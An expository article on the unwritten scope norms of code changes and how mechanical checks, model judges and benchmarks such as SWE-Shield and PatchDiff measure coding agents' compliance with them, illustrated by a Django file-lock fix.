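# Unwritten expectations about the scope of code changes, and who can check them

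## What is expected of a code change beyond what was asked?

A change to an existing program usually starts with a request, when a user reports a bug or asks for a feature. A programmer edits the files to produce a *diff* (or *patch*), which lists the lines added, removed or replaced in each file. A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks an added one. On a shared project, the programmer then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to apply the diff to the project's code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) describes how open-source projects divide the work. Outsiders propose changes, and *maintainers* review each proposal and have the authority to *merge* it into the code or reject it.

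Most projects also run automatic checks on a pull request. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that call the software with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A *linter* reads the code without running it and flags things like unused variables and bad formatting. Both are *mechanical checks*, meaning that a fixed procedure determines the result and no one has to interpret what someone meant. A script that compares the edited files with a list of permitted files is also a mechanical check.

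A *coding agent* is a language model that reads a repository (a project's files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's *best practices* for the agent Claude Code describe a user who explains what he wants, then watches the agent work, redirects it or walks away. The resulting diff goes through the same tests and review as any other.

### Stated scope and implied norms

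The user states some of the limits on a change in the request, by naming the bug and perhaps the files the agent may edit and the tests that must pass. These limits are the stated scope. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its agent Codex recommends that a request include a goal, the relevant context, constraints such as standards and conventions, and a condition for being finished. But a project of any age has more conventions than anyone would type into a prompt.

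An *implied scope norm* is a user's expectation, not stated in the request, about what a code change may do. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic tells users to think of the model as a brilliant new employee who lacks context on their "norms and workflows". Human contributors face the same expectations. Raskin and colleagues note that maintainers consider whether a contribution fits the project's conventions, design and architecture, as well as whether it is technically correct. Four norms account for most of these expectations.

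**Match the existing style and reuse existing abstractions.** Suppose a website needs to turn the title "My First Post" into the address "my-first-post":

```python
slug = slugify(title)                    # the project's own helper
slug = title.lower().replace(" ", "-")   # the same job, written again
```

Both lines work for this title, but the helper may also handle accents and punctuation, and whoever later fixes a bug in it will not know that a copy exists.

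**Respect the reasons behind the present design.** Code often looks wasteful to someone who does not know why it is there:

```diff
-for account in sorted(accounts): lock(account)
+for account in accounts: lock(account)
```

Removing the sort that fixes the order in which accounts are locked saves a little time, but it allows two processes to lock the same pair of accounts in opposite orders, after which each waits forever for the other. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, describe a real case of this kind from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A contributor fixed duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The patch passed the tests and was merged, but developers later reverted it because `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django applications use. The issue stayed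 open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed the tests. The agent missed what they call a *design constraint*, a project-specific rule about how to build something. Such rules are often recorded only in old review discussions.

**Leave defaults and error handling alone unless the task needs them changed.** A default is the value a function uses when its caller does not supply one:

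```diff
-def fetch(url, timeout=10):
+def fetch(url, timeout=None):
```

Removing a ten-second limit might help someone with one slow download, but every other caller who relied on it will now wait indefinitely for a dead server. Similarly, if new code catches an error that used to stop the program with a message, and then carries on, often nobody learns of the fault.

**Keep refactoring in proportion to the task.** *Refactoring* means restructuring code without meaning to change what it does. If the task is to include the last row of a table, this is the entire fix:

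```diff
-return rows[start:end]
+return rows[start:end + 1]
```

An agent might also rename `rows`, split the function in two and tidy nearby functions. Each edit may be an improvement, but the reviewer has to read all of them to find the one that was requested. Changing more than the task requires is *over-editing*, and restructuring mixed into a change made for another purpose is *tangled refactoring*. The norm is to keep a change in proportion to the task, since some bugs can't be fixed properly without restructuring.

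Companies that sell coding agents have started to write these expectations down. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* offers a starter prompt that tells the agent to follow existing patterns and helpers, preserve intended behavior, and add "no broad catches or silent defaults". The prompt also tells it to address the root cause, not merely "a narrow slice", and to carry a change through all the relevant parts of the application. One could justify a small patch from the first set of instructions and quite a large one from the second. OpenAI's later guidance, *Using GPT-6.2*, leaves more of this to users and advises them to specify "how narrowly to scope a change" and any behavior that existing callers rely on.

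### A file lock in Django

Django has a small function, `lock()`, that programs use to keep two processes from writing to the same file at once. On Linux and similar systems it hands the job to the operating system through a Python function called `fcntl.flock()`. The caller can wait until the file is free, or add the flag `LOCK_NB` (for "non-blocking") and get an answer immediately. Until 2020 the code read:

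```python
def lock(f, flags):
    ret = fcntl.flock(_fd(f), flags)
    return ret == 0
```

In *Bug in posix implementation of django/core/files/locks.py* (2020), jamercee, a Django user, pointed out that `lock()` could never return True. On success, `flock()` returns `None`, Python's empty value, which does not equal 0, so `lock()` returned False even when it had obtained the lock. On failure, `flock()` raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Anyone using the non-blocking mode therefore had no usable return value.

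The fix went from request to merge in six days. Mariusz Felisiak, a Django maintainer, accepted the report on 10 September, the day after it arrived, and asked for a pull request with tests. Hasan Ramezani opened pull request 13410 on 11 September. On 14 September, Felisiak marked it as needing documentation and improvement, and Ramezani cleared both marks within three hours. Felisiak merged it the next morning.

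The report had come with a proposed fix, and what Django merged differs from it in one important respect. On the left is the code as it still stands in Django 6.0, and on the right is jamercee's proposal:

```
Merged by Django                         Proposed in the bug report

def lock(f, flags):                      def lock(f, flags):
    try:                                     try:
        fcntl.flock(_fd(f), flags)               fcntl.flock(_fd(f), flags)
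        return True                              return True
    except BlockingIOError:                  except OSError:
        return False                             return False

def unlock(f):                           def unlock(f):
    fcntl.flock(_fd(f), fcntl.LOCK_UN)       try:
    return True                                  fcntl.flock(_fd(f), fcntl.LOCK_UN)


return True


except OSError:


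return False
```

Yu and colleagues included this issue in a benchmark of design constraints, with the constraint that `lock()` should catch only `BlockingIOError`. The agent's patch caught every `OSError`, as the proposal in the right-hand column does.

The difference matters because exceptions in Python form a family tree. `OSError` is the general class for operating-system failures and `BlockingIOError` is one branch of it, so code that catches `OSError` catches `BlockingIOError` and everything else below it too. In a documentation commit, Python's *Add links to errnos referenced in exceptions docs*, the developers list the error codes that belong to `BlockingIOError`. Of the errors that the Linux man-pages' *flock(2)* list for this call, only `EWOULDBLOCK` is among them. The two versions of `lock()` therefore treat the failures as follows:

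| What went wrong | Merged version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Another process has the lock, and the caller chose not to wait (`EWOULDBLOCK`) | returns False | returns False |
| The file is not open (`EBADF`) | raises an exception | returns False |
| The requested operation is invalid (`EINVAL`) | raises an exception | returns False |
| The kernel has no memory left for lock records (`ENOLCK`) | raises an exception | returns False |

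With the broad version, a caller cannot tell a busy file from one it can never lock. A program that waits a second and retries whenever it gets False will retry forever on the second kind. A test that locks a file, tries to lock it again and expects False will pass with either version.

Callers that ignore the return value fare worse. One is the usage example at the top of Django's source file, which calls `lock()` without `LOCK_NB` and writes to the file on the next line. With the merged version, that call waits for its turn, and any real failure raises an exception before the write. With the broad version, if locking fails, the write goes ahead without a lock and no error appears. Such failures do happen. Tredinnick, a Django developer, wrote in an older ticket that `flock()` raises an error on some NFS network drives. In another Django ticket, a user found that locking failed on volumes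 mounted over AFP, an Apple file-sharing protocol, but worked on local volumes.

The bug report contains the broad catch, and jamercee offered it as the correct implementation, so an agent that follows the report closely will reproduce it, even though the project wanted something different. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's rule against broad catches would have ruled this one out. Python raises `OSError` when `flock()` fails, and whether catching it is too broad depends on what Django's callers do with the result.

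The merged version caused breakage too. Django's release notes for version 3.2 (2021) list the narrow catch itself as a backward-incompatible change, so Yu and colleagues are only half right that the constraint was meant to prevent backward-incompatible behaviour. When a file was already locked, `lock()` now returned False instead of raising `BlockingIOError`. Dailloux described one result in *Django cron file lock breaks with django 3.2*. The package django-cron, which runs scheduled jobs, had relied on the exception to stop a job from starting twice. After the upgrade, his jobs ran several times at once and used up the available database connections. A maintainer replied that the developers had "discussed possible options and decided to catch only BlockingIOError", and that the function was a private part of Django that outside packages should not rely on. Another project took much longer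 to notice the change. In Review Board's *Fix locking in the extension manager* (2026), a developer traced an occasional test failure to it and realised that the lock in Djblets, a library built on Django, had been doing nothing.

So the constraint allows some changes to what callers see. Django's maintainers made such a change for only one outcome, a busy file, which a non-blocking caller expects and has to handle. Every other failure still raises an exception. If they had merged the broad version, django-cron and Djblets would have lost those other exceptions as well.

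### Why anyone needs a verdict

Someone has to decide whether a patch with `except OSError` in it is acceptable, and what they need depends on how the decision will be used. A team collecting examples to train a model labels each patch good or bad, and the model learns to imitate those labelled good. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, the verdict is part of the score, and the trainers need verdicts on far more attempts than any maintainer could read. A maintainer reviewing a pull request needs a verdict on only one change and can ask its author a question first. In all of these settings, a checker can pass a violation (a *miss*) or flag an acceptable change (a *false alarm*). A miss on the Django patch would let the broad catch into the code, the training examples or the behaviour that training rewards. A maintainer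 can overrule a false alarm and merge the change, but in an automated training run the wrong score affects the model's training unless somebody audits it.

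## Why can the text of a change not show whether it met these expectations?

The easiest way to judge a change would be to check only its diff. Such a check could count the changed lines, compare the edited files with a list, or search the added code for patterns such as `except OSError`. These checks are useful, but there is a hard limit on how well they can judge whether a change follows implied norms, and a change to a single number is enough to show it.

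### One diff, two tasks

Suppose an agent doubles the default time limit, in seconds, of a program's download function:

```diff
-def fetch(url, timeout=30):
+def fetch(url, timeout=60):
```

A patch raises the default download timeout from 30 seconds to 60. In one task, this is what the user asked for: "Raise the default download timeout to 60 seconds." In another task, the user wrote: "The nightly import fails because our supplier's server takes 45 seconds to answer. Please fix it." The same patch repairs the import and passes the tests. But forty other places in the program also call `fetch()` without a timeout, and one of them serves a web page whose visitors now wait 60 seconds instead of 30 to learn that a server is down. This user expected the import job to call `fetch(url, timeout=60)` and the default to stay the same.

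The two diffs are identical, so a checker given only the diff has to return the same verdict for both, and it will be wrong about one of them. If this diff appears 100 times and users asked for it in 70 of those cases, the checker can pass them all and miss 30 violations, or flag them all and raise 70 false alarms. In general, if a share $p$ of identical diffs is acceptable, the error rate on them cannot fall below the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, whether the checker is a short script or a large language model.

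Showing the checker the request as well helps a lot. It settles the case where the user asked for 60 seconds, but not fully the import case, because requests don't mention most acceptable edits either. If the import job were the only caller of `fetch()`, raising the default would be a reasonable fix.

Even when two diffs differ, the difference may not show what the maintainers expected. For example, neither version of Django's `lock()` shows which exceptions they wanted callers to see. The program's output may not show what was expected either. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, note that two patches can produce the same expected output by following different policies. A shop might ship an order for free because it exceeds 50 euros or because the customer is a member, and a test order that meets both conditions gives the same result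 under either rule. In a small demonstration with GPT-5.4-mini, they tried three ways of carrying corrections forward from one repair to the next. All three reproduced the 8 approved cases, but they passed only 14, 17 and 16 of the 21 withheld cases. The demonstration used one model and one order of cases, so it is weak evidence for ranking the three methods, but the failures show that code can match every recorded example and still have the wrong rule.

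### Where the deciding facts are

In the import case, whether the change met expectations depends on the other callers, which an agent can find by searching the repository. For a published library, an agent can't find them all, because many are in other people's programs. Nobody at Django had a list of the packages that relied on the old behaviour of `lock()`.

Other facts are in past reviews. Yu and colleagues collected design constraints and recorded for each one the design problem, the options that reviewers had considered, the condition under which each option applies, and code that illustrates it. They found that one comment often mixes several constraints, and that the reasoning behind a single constraint may be scattered over several pull requests. For each task they therefore searched the discussion of the pull request that resolved it, and then those of other pull requests in the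 project's history. A reviewer with only the diff and the bug report would not have this information.

Sometimes the fact missing from a change's text is elsewhere in the same file. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Some text contains surrogates, special codes that the library's encoder can't accept. The existing code catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the repair on the existing path, as requested, but its new path calls the same encoder without the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional checks. The added lines look fine on their own because the fault is the repair they leave out.

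### Size and proportion

A single limit on the number of changed lines would be a poor test for over-editing, because patch sizes vary widely between projects. Yu and colleagues report that patches average 12.99 changed lines in a set of tasks from Django and SymPy, a mathematics library. In a second set, from four larger applications, they average 197.92 lines and run up to 2,028. A limit just under 100 lines would allow 303 of the 306 patches in the first set but reject many in the second. It would also allow a 60-line rewrite for a bug that needed only `+ 1`.

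A separate size limit for each project would fit better than a single one, but the longest patch in the Django and SymPy set still has 156 lines, twelve times the average. To judge whether a change is proportionate, a checker has to compare what the agent changed with what the task needed, and the diff shows only what the agent changed. If the developers have already solved the task, their patch gives an estimate of what it needed. Otherwise, a checker can revert blocks of the agent's patch and rerun the tests to see which ones the task needed, but this method is only as reliable as the tests.

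### Rules with conditions

He and colleagues write a norm as $n = (r, s, c, e)$, where $r$ is the required behaviour, $s$ the files it covers, $c$ the condition that activates it and $e$ any exception. Most of the difficulty is in $c$ and $e$. Their example comes from Jinja, a template-filling library whose filters transform values. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` turn a list into a single value and return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty, which suggests that all filters that turn a list into a single value should do the same. But `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string, so He and colleagues' system narrowed the rule to filters that select an element from the list.

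That rule is better, but it still needs interpreting. Suppose an agent adds a `median` filter. The median of three numbers is one of the three, while the median of four is usually the average of the middle two. People could disagree about whether `median` "selects an element", and they would have to settle that before deciding whether the patch broke the rule. Yu and colleagues ran into the same problem and gave their checker a third verdict, Neutral, for constraints whose condition the patch does not meet.

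An agent may also have to choose between two conflicting rules. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) uses 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently follows one convention and the instruction file asks for another. The feature requests mention neither. The researchers ran each project with and without an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the code and report every inconsistency it found. Following the code is sometimes wrong, however. The file may be years out of date, or the team may have written it last week to begin moving the code to a new convention, and the agent would see the same file and code in both cases. The instruction to report inconsistencies is therefore probably more valuable than the instruction to follow the code.

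### Three kinds of resistance

Norms resist mechanical checks for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

**Nobody has written the norm down.** Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, created this situation on purpose by removing requirements from the descriptions of 49 short programming problems and turning them into hidden tests. One description asked for the unique elements of a list but left out that they should be in ascending order. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions that passed the visible test, an average of 54.5% per problem failed a hidden test. For GPT-4.1, the average was 63.5%. On nearly every problem, either all of a model's passing solutions failed a hidden test or none did, so chance variation explains little of this. Each requirement became an ordinary test as soon as someone wrote it down. The percentages are weak evidence about real projects, because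 one person decided what the "intent" was and some of it could not have been guessed. For example, one hidden test required a function that swaps upper and lower case to reverse any string without letters.

**The norm is written down, but nobody has coded a check for it.** Jinja's contribution guide requires every code change to include an entry in `CHANGES.rst`. He and colleagues report that an agent running on Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a filter, added tests, updated the documentation in the code and passed 171 functional checks, but did not edit `CHANGES.rst`. A script of a few lines could have caught the omission.

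**Applying the norm takes judgement even when it is written down.** *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) quotes a rule from the instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Under the rule, a component must not use another component's storage keys only to change the other component, and its developers must come up with a "proper API" instead (the set of functions that one piece of code offers to others). A script can find storage keys but can't decide whether an API is proper, and a longer definition would only add more words to interpret. An instruction such as "Keep refactoring in proportion to the task" has the same problem.

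A specific decision can be easy to check even when the principle behind it is not. One search of the code is enough to check the rule "`lock()` must catch only `BlockingIOError`", but only someone who knows the callers can check whether a change follows the principle "catch only what callers can handle".

### Compiling written rules into checks

If a written rule only needs someone to code it, a language model can do the coding. This is the best argument against treating implied norms as uncheckable, and Sharma built a system to carry it out. ContextCov starts from `AGENTS.md`, a text file of project rules for agents. It splits the file by its headings and has a model rewrite each rule so that it stands alone. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests, where pytest is a program for running tests. A model then sorts the rules into four groups, and each group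 gets its own kind of check:

| Rules about | Checks | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 296 | A wrapper intercepts the agent's command and blocks it if a rule forbids it |
| Code patterns | 241 | A query searches the parsed code, for example for a forbidden function call |
| Structure | 158 | A script maps which modules import which and looks for forbidden links or misplaced files |
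| Design principles | 93 | A language model reads the change and issues a warning |

Sharma ran the 788 checks over the existing code of 12 Python projects and got 5,435 flags. Human annotators checked 384 of them and judged 82.81% correct. He then had an agent running on GPT-5.2 attempt 300 tasks from the same projects. The agent finished 88.3% of the tasks without a violation when it received the checks' output as feedback for up to five rounds, and 67.0% when it had only the instruction file. The feedback did not lower the share of tasks the agent solved, which was 57.3% with it and 53.0% without.

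In a third arm, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised each patch in prose, and compliance was 50.3%, lower than with no feedback. However, the paper reports exactly the same result for Opus's own verdict on those patches, 151 clean patches out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations per patch, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Another limit of the 88.3% figure is that ContextCov's own checks produced it, and the agent had seen their output while it worked. The result shows that an agent will usually fix what an executable check reports, but not that maintainers would have found the patches acceptable. The tasks also came without instruction files, so a language model wrote the files from contribution guides and configuration settings.

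The 5,435 flags concern code that the projects had already accepted. If more than four fifths of them are genuine breaches, the maintainers overlooked thousands of violations, adopted the rules later, or apply them more loosely than the text suggests. If the last explanation is right, checks that follow the text faithfully would enforce a norm that nobody holds. ContextCov makes this more likely by reading ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it responds to "Use pnpm" by blocking three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can override a false alarm or write a more precise rule, which is a fair defence when a developer is present to do so.

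Sharma leaves out rules that are missing or too vague, arguing that nobody can enforce them without asking their author. ContextCov therefore works well for written rules that lacked a check, and uses a model for those that need judgement. For the timeout, a team could write the rule "Do not change a default unless the task requires it." A query would find the change from 30 to 60 in both tasks, but a person or model would still have to read the request to decide whether the task required it.

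### Inferring rules that nobody wrote

He and colleagues also try to identify the unwritten norms. Their system, RepoNorm, looks for patterns in a project's code, proposes a rule, and lists the places where the rule should hold. It then checks those places for counterexamples and may narrow the rule once, as it did for Jinja's filters. If a question remains, it searches the project's version history. The agent receives the surviving rules with the evidence for each.

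In a sample of the rules that RepoNorm produced, 86% were correct. He and colleagues tested three models on 121 tasks and used automated checks to score compliance with the norms that applied. Compliance was a relative 7.42 to 10.77% higher than with no added guidance. For norms that the task description omitted, the gain was 11.34 to 17.69%. Compliance improved most for contribution requirements such as changelog entries, by 31.64 to 45.44%, and less for norms about the program's behaviour.

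In their benchmark, He and colleagues wrote automated checks for the norms, including some that no document states. These checks weaken Yu and colleagues' claim that design constraints are "non-executable", though the constraints are "context-dependent", as they also say. An unwritten norm can often be inferred from code that follows it in many places.

A decision that a project made only once leaves no such pattern. Django has one `lock()` function, so counting cases can't reveal why its catch is narrow. RepoNorm reads files and version history, but many of the constraints that Yu and colleagues found came from review discussions, which are stored elsewhere. A regular pattern may also be only a habit. If forty callers use the 30-second default, that doesn't show whether 60 seconds would cause a problem for any of them. Wrong rules also do harm. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*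 (2026) remarks about architecture that written guidance helps only if it is right.

### Scoring how unusual a patch looks

An older approach skips the rules and asks whether new code resembles the project's existing code. A statistical language model trained on the project predicts each token (a name, number or symbol) from the ones before it. The usual score is the cross-entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

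which is the model's average surprise over the $n$ tokens of a piece of code. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) describes a tool, NATURALIZE, that rejects code whose names or formatting look too unusual. A threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. To test it, the researchers changed one name or one formatting choice in a snippet, or left the snippet alone, and recorded whether the tool rejected it.

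Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to measure how similar real contributions were to a project's existing code. Rejected changes were significantly less similar than accepted ones. Less similar changes were also more likely to get a thorough review, and contributors' code became more similar to the project's as they gained experience. So similarity is some evidence of what maintainers will accept.

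*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) found that the cross-entropy of edited code depends heavily on that of the original, so a clumsy edit to very ordinary code can score better than a good edit to odd code. The change in cross-entropy between the two versions separated natural from unnatural edits more reliably.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would measure only style. `timeout=60` is about as ordinary as `timeout=30`. Django had to revert a call to `distinct()`, though such calls are common in Django code, and plenty of Python programs catch `OSError`. Conversely, the first use of a better pattern in an old project is bound to look strange.

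A score can also predict acceptance without detecting violations of any norm. In *Which Pull Requests Get Accepted and Why?* (2020), Dey trained a model on 483,988 pull requests to JavaScript packages, using properties of the author, the request and the project. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random accepted request above a random rejected one, was 0.95. It was 0.89 without properties that change after submission, and fell to 0.77 for future requests to a single package, Bootstrap. Generic code quality seems to matter much less. *Does code quality affect pull request* (2020) found that warnings from PMD, a tool that searches code for poor patterns, had no influence on whether maintainers accepted a pull request.

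### Comparing behaviour before and after

A changed default is easy to expose by running the program. For example, if a server takes 45 seconds to answer a `fetch()` call that doesn't specify a timeout, the old code raises an error and the new code returns the file. A tool that generated such tests would catch many changes to defaults and error handling that the project's own tests miss.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) presents a tool of this type, PatchDiff. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, and it counts a patch as correct if the patch passes the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agent systems, and this alone showed that 7.8% were wrong.

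PatchDiff then compared each patch with the developers' fix. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and selects at most ten. For each function, it prompts GPT-4o mini with both patches to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

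One agent-written patch removed an error that should have stayed. In SymPy, creating a point with ordinary coordinates could raise an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the valid errors along with the false one. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, and no error appeared.

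Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. Of these, 21 differed because the agent had added or changed behaviour that the developers had not, and only 4 because the agent had left out something that the developers' patch did. The inspectors judged 22 patches wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the repository, the test results and the developers' patch. From the 22, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. The agents are now old, so that rate may well have changed. The undecided cases are less likely to go out of date, because they come from what the issues left unspecified.

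PatchDiff also had a finished solution to compare each patch with, which a user with a new task lacks. The user can only compare the patch with the old code, and a bug fix has to change what the old code did. In the timeout example, the 45-second test shows the same difference whether the user asked for a 60-second timeout or for a working import.

Having the developers' solution doesn't always help either. One issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, reported a crash when saving a figure. The figure held a reference to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and Python could not save the canvas. The agent's patch drops the canvas, so a reloaded figure has none, while the developers' patch keeps it accessible after reloading. The issue is only about stopping the crash and doesn't indicate whether anyone needs the canvas afterwards, so Wang and colleagues left the agent's patch among the 51.

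## How often do agents break a project's design, style and error-handling conventions?

The rate depends on which conventions one counts. Haing and colleagues hid a requirement of ascending order in a problem about unique list elements, and every solution that passed the visible test broke it. When they hid the same requirement in a problem about the prime factors of a number, every solution met it, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. So a model can follow a convention it was never told about, as long as the most common way of writing the code happens to comply.

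A fair estimate therefore needs a principled way to choose the conventions. For SWE-Shield (April 2026), the benchmark that includes Django's `lock()`, Yu and colleagues took the conventions from what reviewers had asked for in real projects.

### From review comments to constraints

SWE-Shield combines Django and SymPy issues from SWE-bench Verified with issues from four larger applications in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. For each issue, Yu and colleagues collected the pull request that fixed it and the 20 most similar pull requests from the same project. They then used a language model to go through the review comments six at a time and extract each design suggestion with the reviewer's reason, leaving out procedural requests such as "please rebase".

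Authors don't adopt every suggestion reviewers make, so the next step checks which ones they adopted. Suppose a reviewer comments on a line with `except OSError` and asks for a narrower catch. If that line is the same in the final version of the pull request, the system records the suggestion as not adopted. If the line changed, a model checks whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it. The system keeps unadopted suggestions because they can show which alternatives the reviewers considered.

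The system then groups suggestions by how similar they are in meaning (80% of the weight) and how close together they were in the review history (20%). A model turns each group into one or more constraints, for a total of 10,885. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of the sample valid.

Most of these constraints are irrelevant to any given issue, so the system links a constraint to an issue only if the constraint came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, or if it resembles a description of what that fix changed. This gave 2,458 links, which two annotators read in full, with a third settling disagreements. They kept a link only if the constraint had explicit evidence, was specific enough to check against code, and was relevant to the issue. That left 1,787 constraints on 495 issues, or 3.6 per issue.

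### Satisfied, violated and neutral

Three language models vote on whether each constraint applies to an agent's patch and whether the patch follows it, and human annotators agreed with their verdicts about four times in five. Each issue then counts as one of the following:

- **Satisfied:** at least one constraint applies, and the patch follows every constraint that does.
- **Violated:** the patch breaks at least one constraint that applies.
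- **Neutral:** none of the issue's constraints apply to the patch.

The satisfaction, violation and neutral rates add up to 100% of issues. An agent that solves many issues in an unexpected way will have a high neutral rate, which lowers its satisfaction rate even if it violates no conventions. A more informative measure is the satisfied share divided by the sum of the satisfied and violated shares, which leaves out the neutral issues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, this gives 50.20 / (50.20 + 37.15), or 57.5%.

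| Agent program and model | Issues from | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Satisfied, leaving out neutral | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 50.20% | 37.15% | 12.65% | 57.5% | 42.69% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 41.50% | 39.92% | 18.58% | 51.0% | 13.44% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 41.11% | 39.13% | 19.76% | 51.2% | 30.43% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 40.71% | 43.08% | 16.21% | 48.6% | 18.18% |
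| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 42.80% | 36.21% | 20.99% | 54.2% | 76.95% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 39.17% | 36.67% | 24.17% | 51.6% | 73.75% |
| Lingxi 1.5, Kimi K2 | Verified | 32.64% | 43.39% | 23.97% | 42.9% | 70.25% |

The GPT-5 row reverses two percentages that Yu and colleagues appear to have swapped. They print 39.13% as satisfied and 41.11% as violated, but their breakdown by test result shows 13.83% satisfied in passing patches and 27.27% in failing ones, a total of 41.10%.

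All of these models date from 2025. With about 250 issues in each half of the benchmark, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the lower three SWE-agent rows are effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be better than the others, but its lead is small compared with the gap in test results, where it passed more than three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A single violation is also enough to fail an issue, so an agent with a 57% satisfaction rate may still follow most of the individual constraints. For example, if each issue has three constraints and an agent follows each of them 83% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all three on only 57% of issues.

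On the SWE-bench Pro issues, the four models together broke 377 different constraints, and all four broke 35 of them (9.3%). If the models had broken the 1,065 constraints in that half of the benchmark at random and equally often, the expected number broken by all four would be below one. So some conventions are hard for all four models. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with `lock()`, but that constraint comes from Django, which isn't in the SWE-bench Pro half, so it can't be one of the 35. Missing information is only part of the explanation, since violation rates stayed above 30% even when the agents received the constraints.

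SWE-Shield excludes simple style rules, and Yu and colleagues did not sort the constraints by type, so their results give no separate rate for error handling. The more recent evidence on error handling comes from individual cases, such as the missing repair step in He and colleagues' Tiktoken example.

### Does passing the tests make a violation less likely?

The SWE-Shield results also divide patches by whether they passed the tests, but the "violate" label is misleading because it includes neutral patches. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the "pass and violate" share is 20.16% and the "fail and violate" share is 29.64%. Their total of 49.80% consists of 37.15% violations and 12.65% neutral patches, so the share of all patches that passed and broke a constraint is between 7.5% and 20.2%. Of the Gemini 3 Pro patches that passed, between 28% and 47% also broke a constraint.

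Yu and colleagues measure the relationship between tests and constraints with Cramér's V. For a table with two rows and two columns, this is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n},$$

where $n$ is the number of patches and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if passing and satisfying were unrelated. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when one result completely determines the other. Across the seven agents, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.12, and no result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

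On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied the constraints on 53% of the issues where it passed the tests and 48% of those where it failed, giving a V of 0.04. Lingxi had the highest V, with figures of 36% and 24%. That 12-point gap could matter in practice, and the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Yu and colleagues write that they excluded neutral cases from this test, but their published percentages reproduce the reported values of V if neutral patches are counted as violations.

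Passing tests is only weakly associated with complying with the constraints, partly because the constraints exclude descriptions of functional bugs, which are what tests usually catch. The result still matters to anyone who uses a test run to decide whether to accept a patch, because the constraints came from reviewers' requests.

Two later benchmarks support the distinction between working code and acceptable code. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) has one test for the bug and another for a review constraint. It also has two sample repairs, one that passes both tests and one that fixes the bug but fails the constraint test. These repairs show, without a language model as judge, that fixing the bug does not guarantee meeting the constraint. *ANCHOR* (2026), which covers constraints stated in the request, reports that agents sometimes did the reverse, meeting every constraint on a task but failing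 to solve it.

Following design rules can also make it harder to write working code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an experiment in which agents passed 27 percentage points fewer tests, on average, when tasks included more structural constraints, such as required layers.

### The missing human baseline

Yu and colleagues inspected the developers' own patches in SWE-Shield and found that some of the accepted ones also failed to follow the relevant constraints, but they do not report how many. Without a violation rate for people, the agents' rates are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37% would be alarming if merged human patches broke constraints on 5% of issues, but unremarkable if they did so on 30%.

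Running the same three judges on the merged patches would give a baseline. A high violation rate there would mean that the judges make mistakes or that maintainers don't insist on the constraints, and either would inflate the agents' rates too. Merged patches have been through review, though, so the first version that a human contributor submitted would be a closer comparison for the agents' unreviewed patches.

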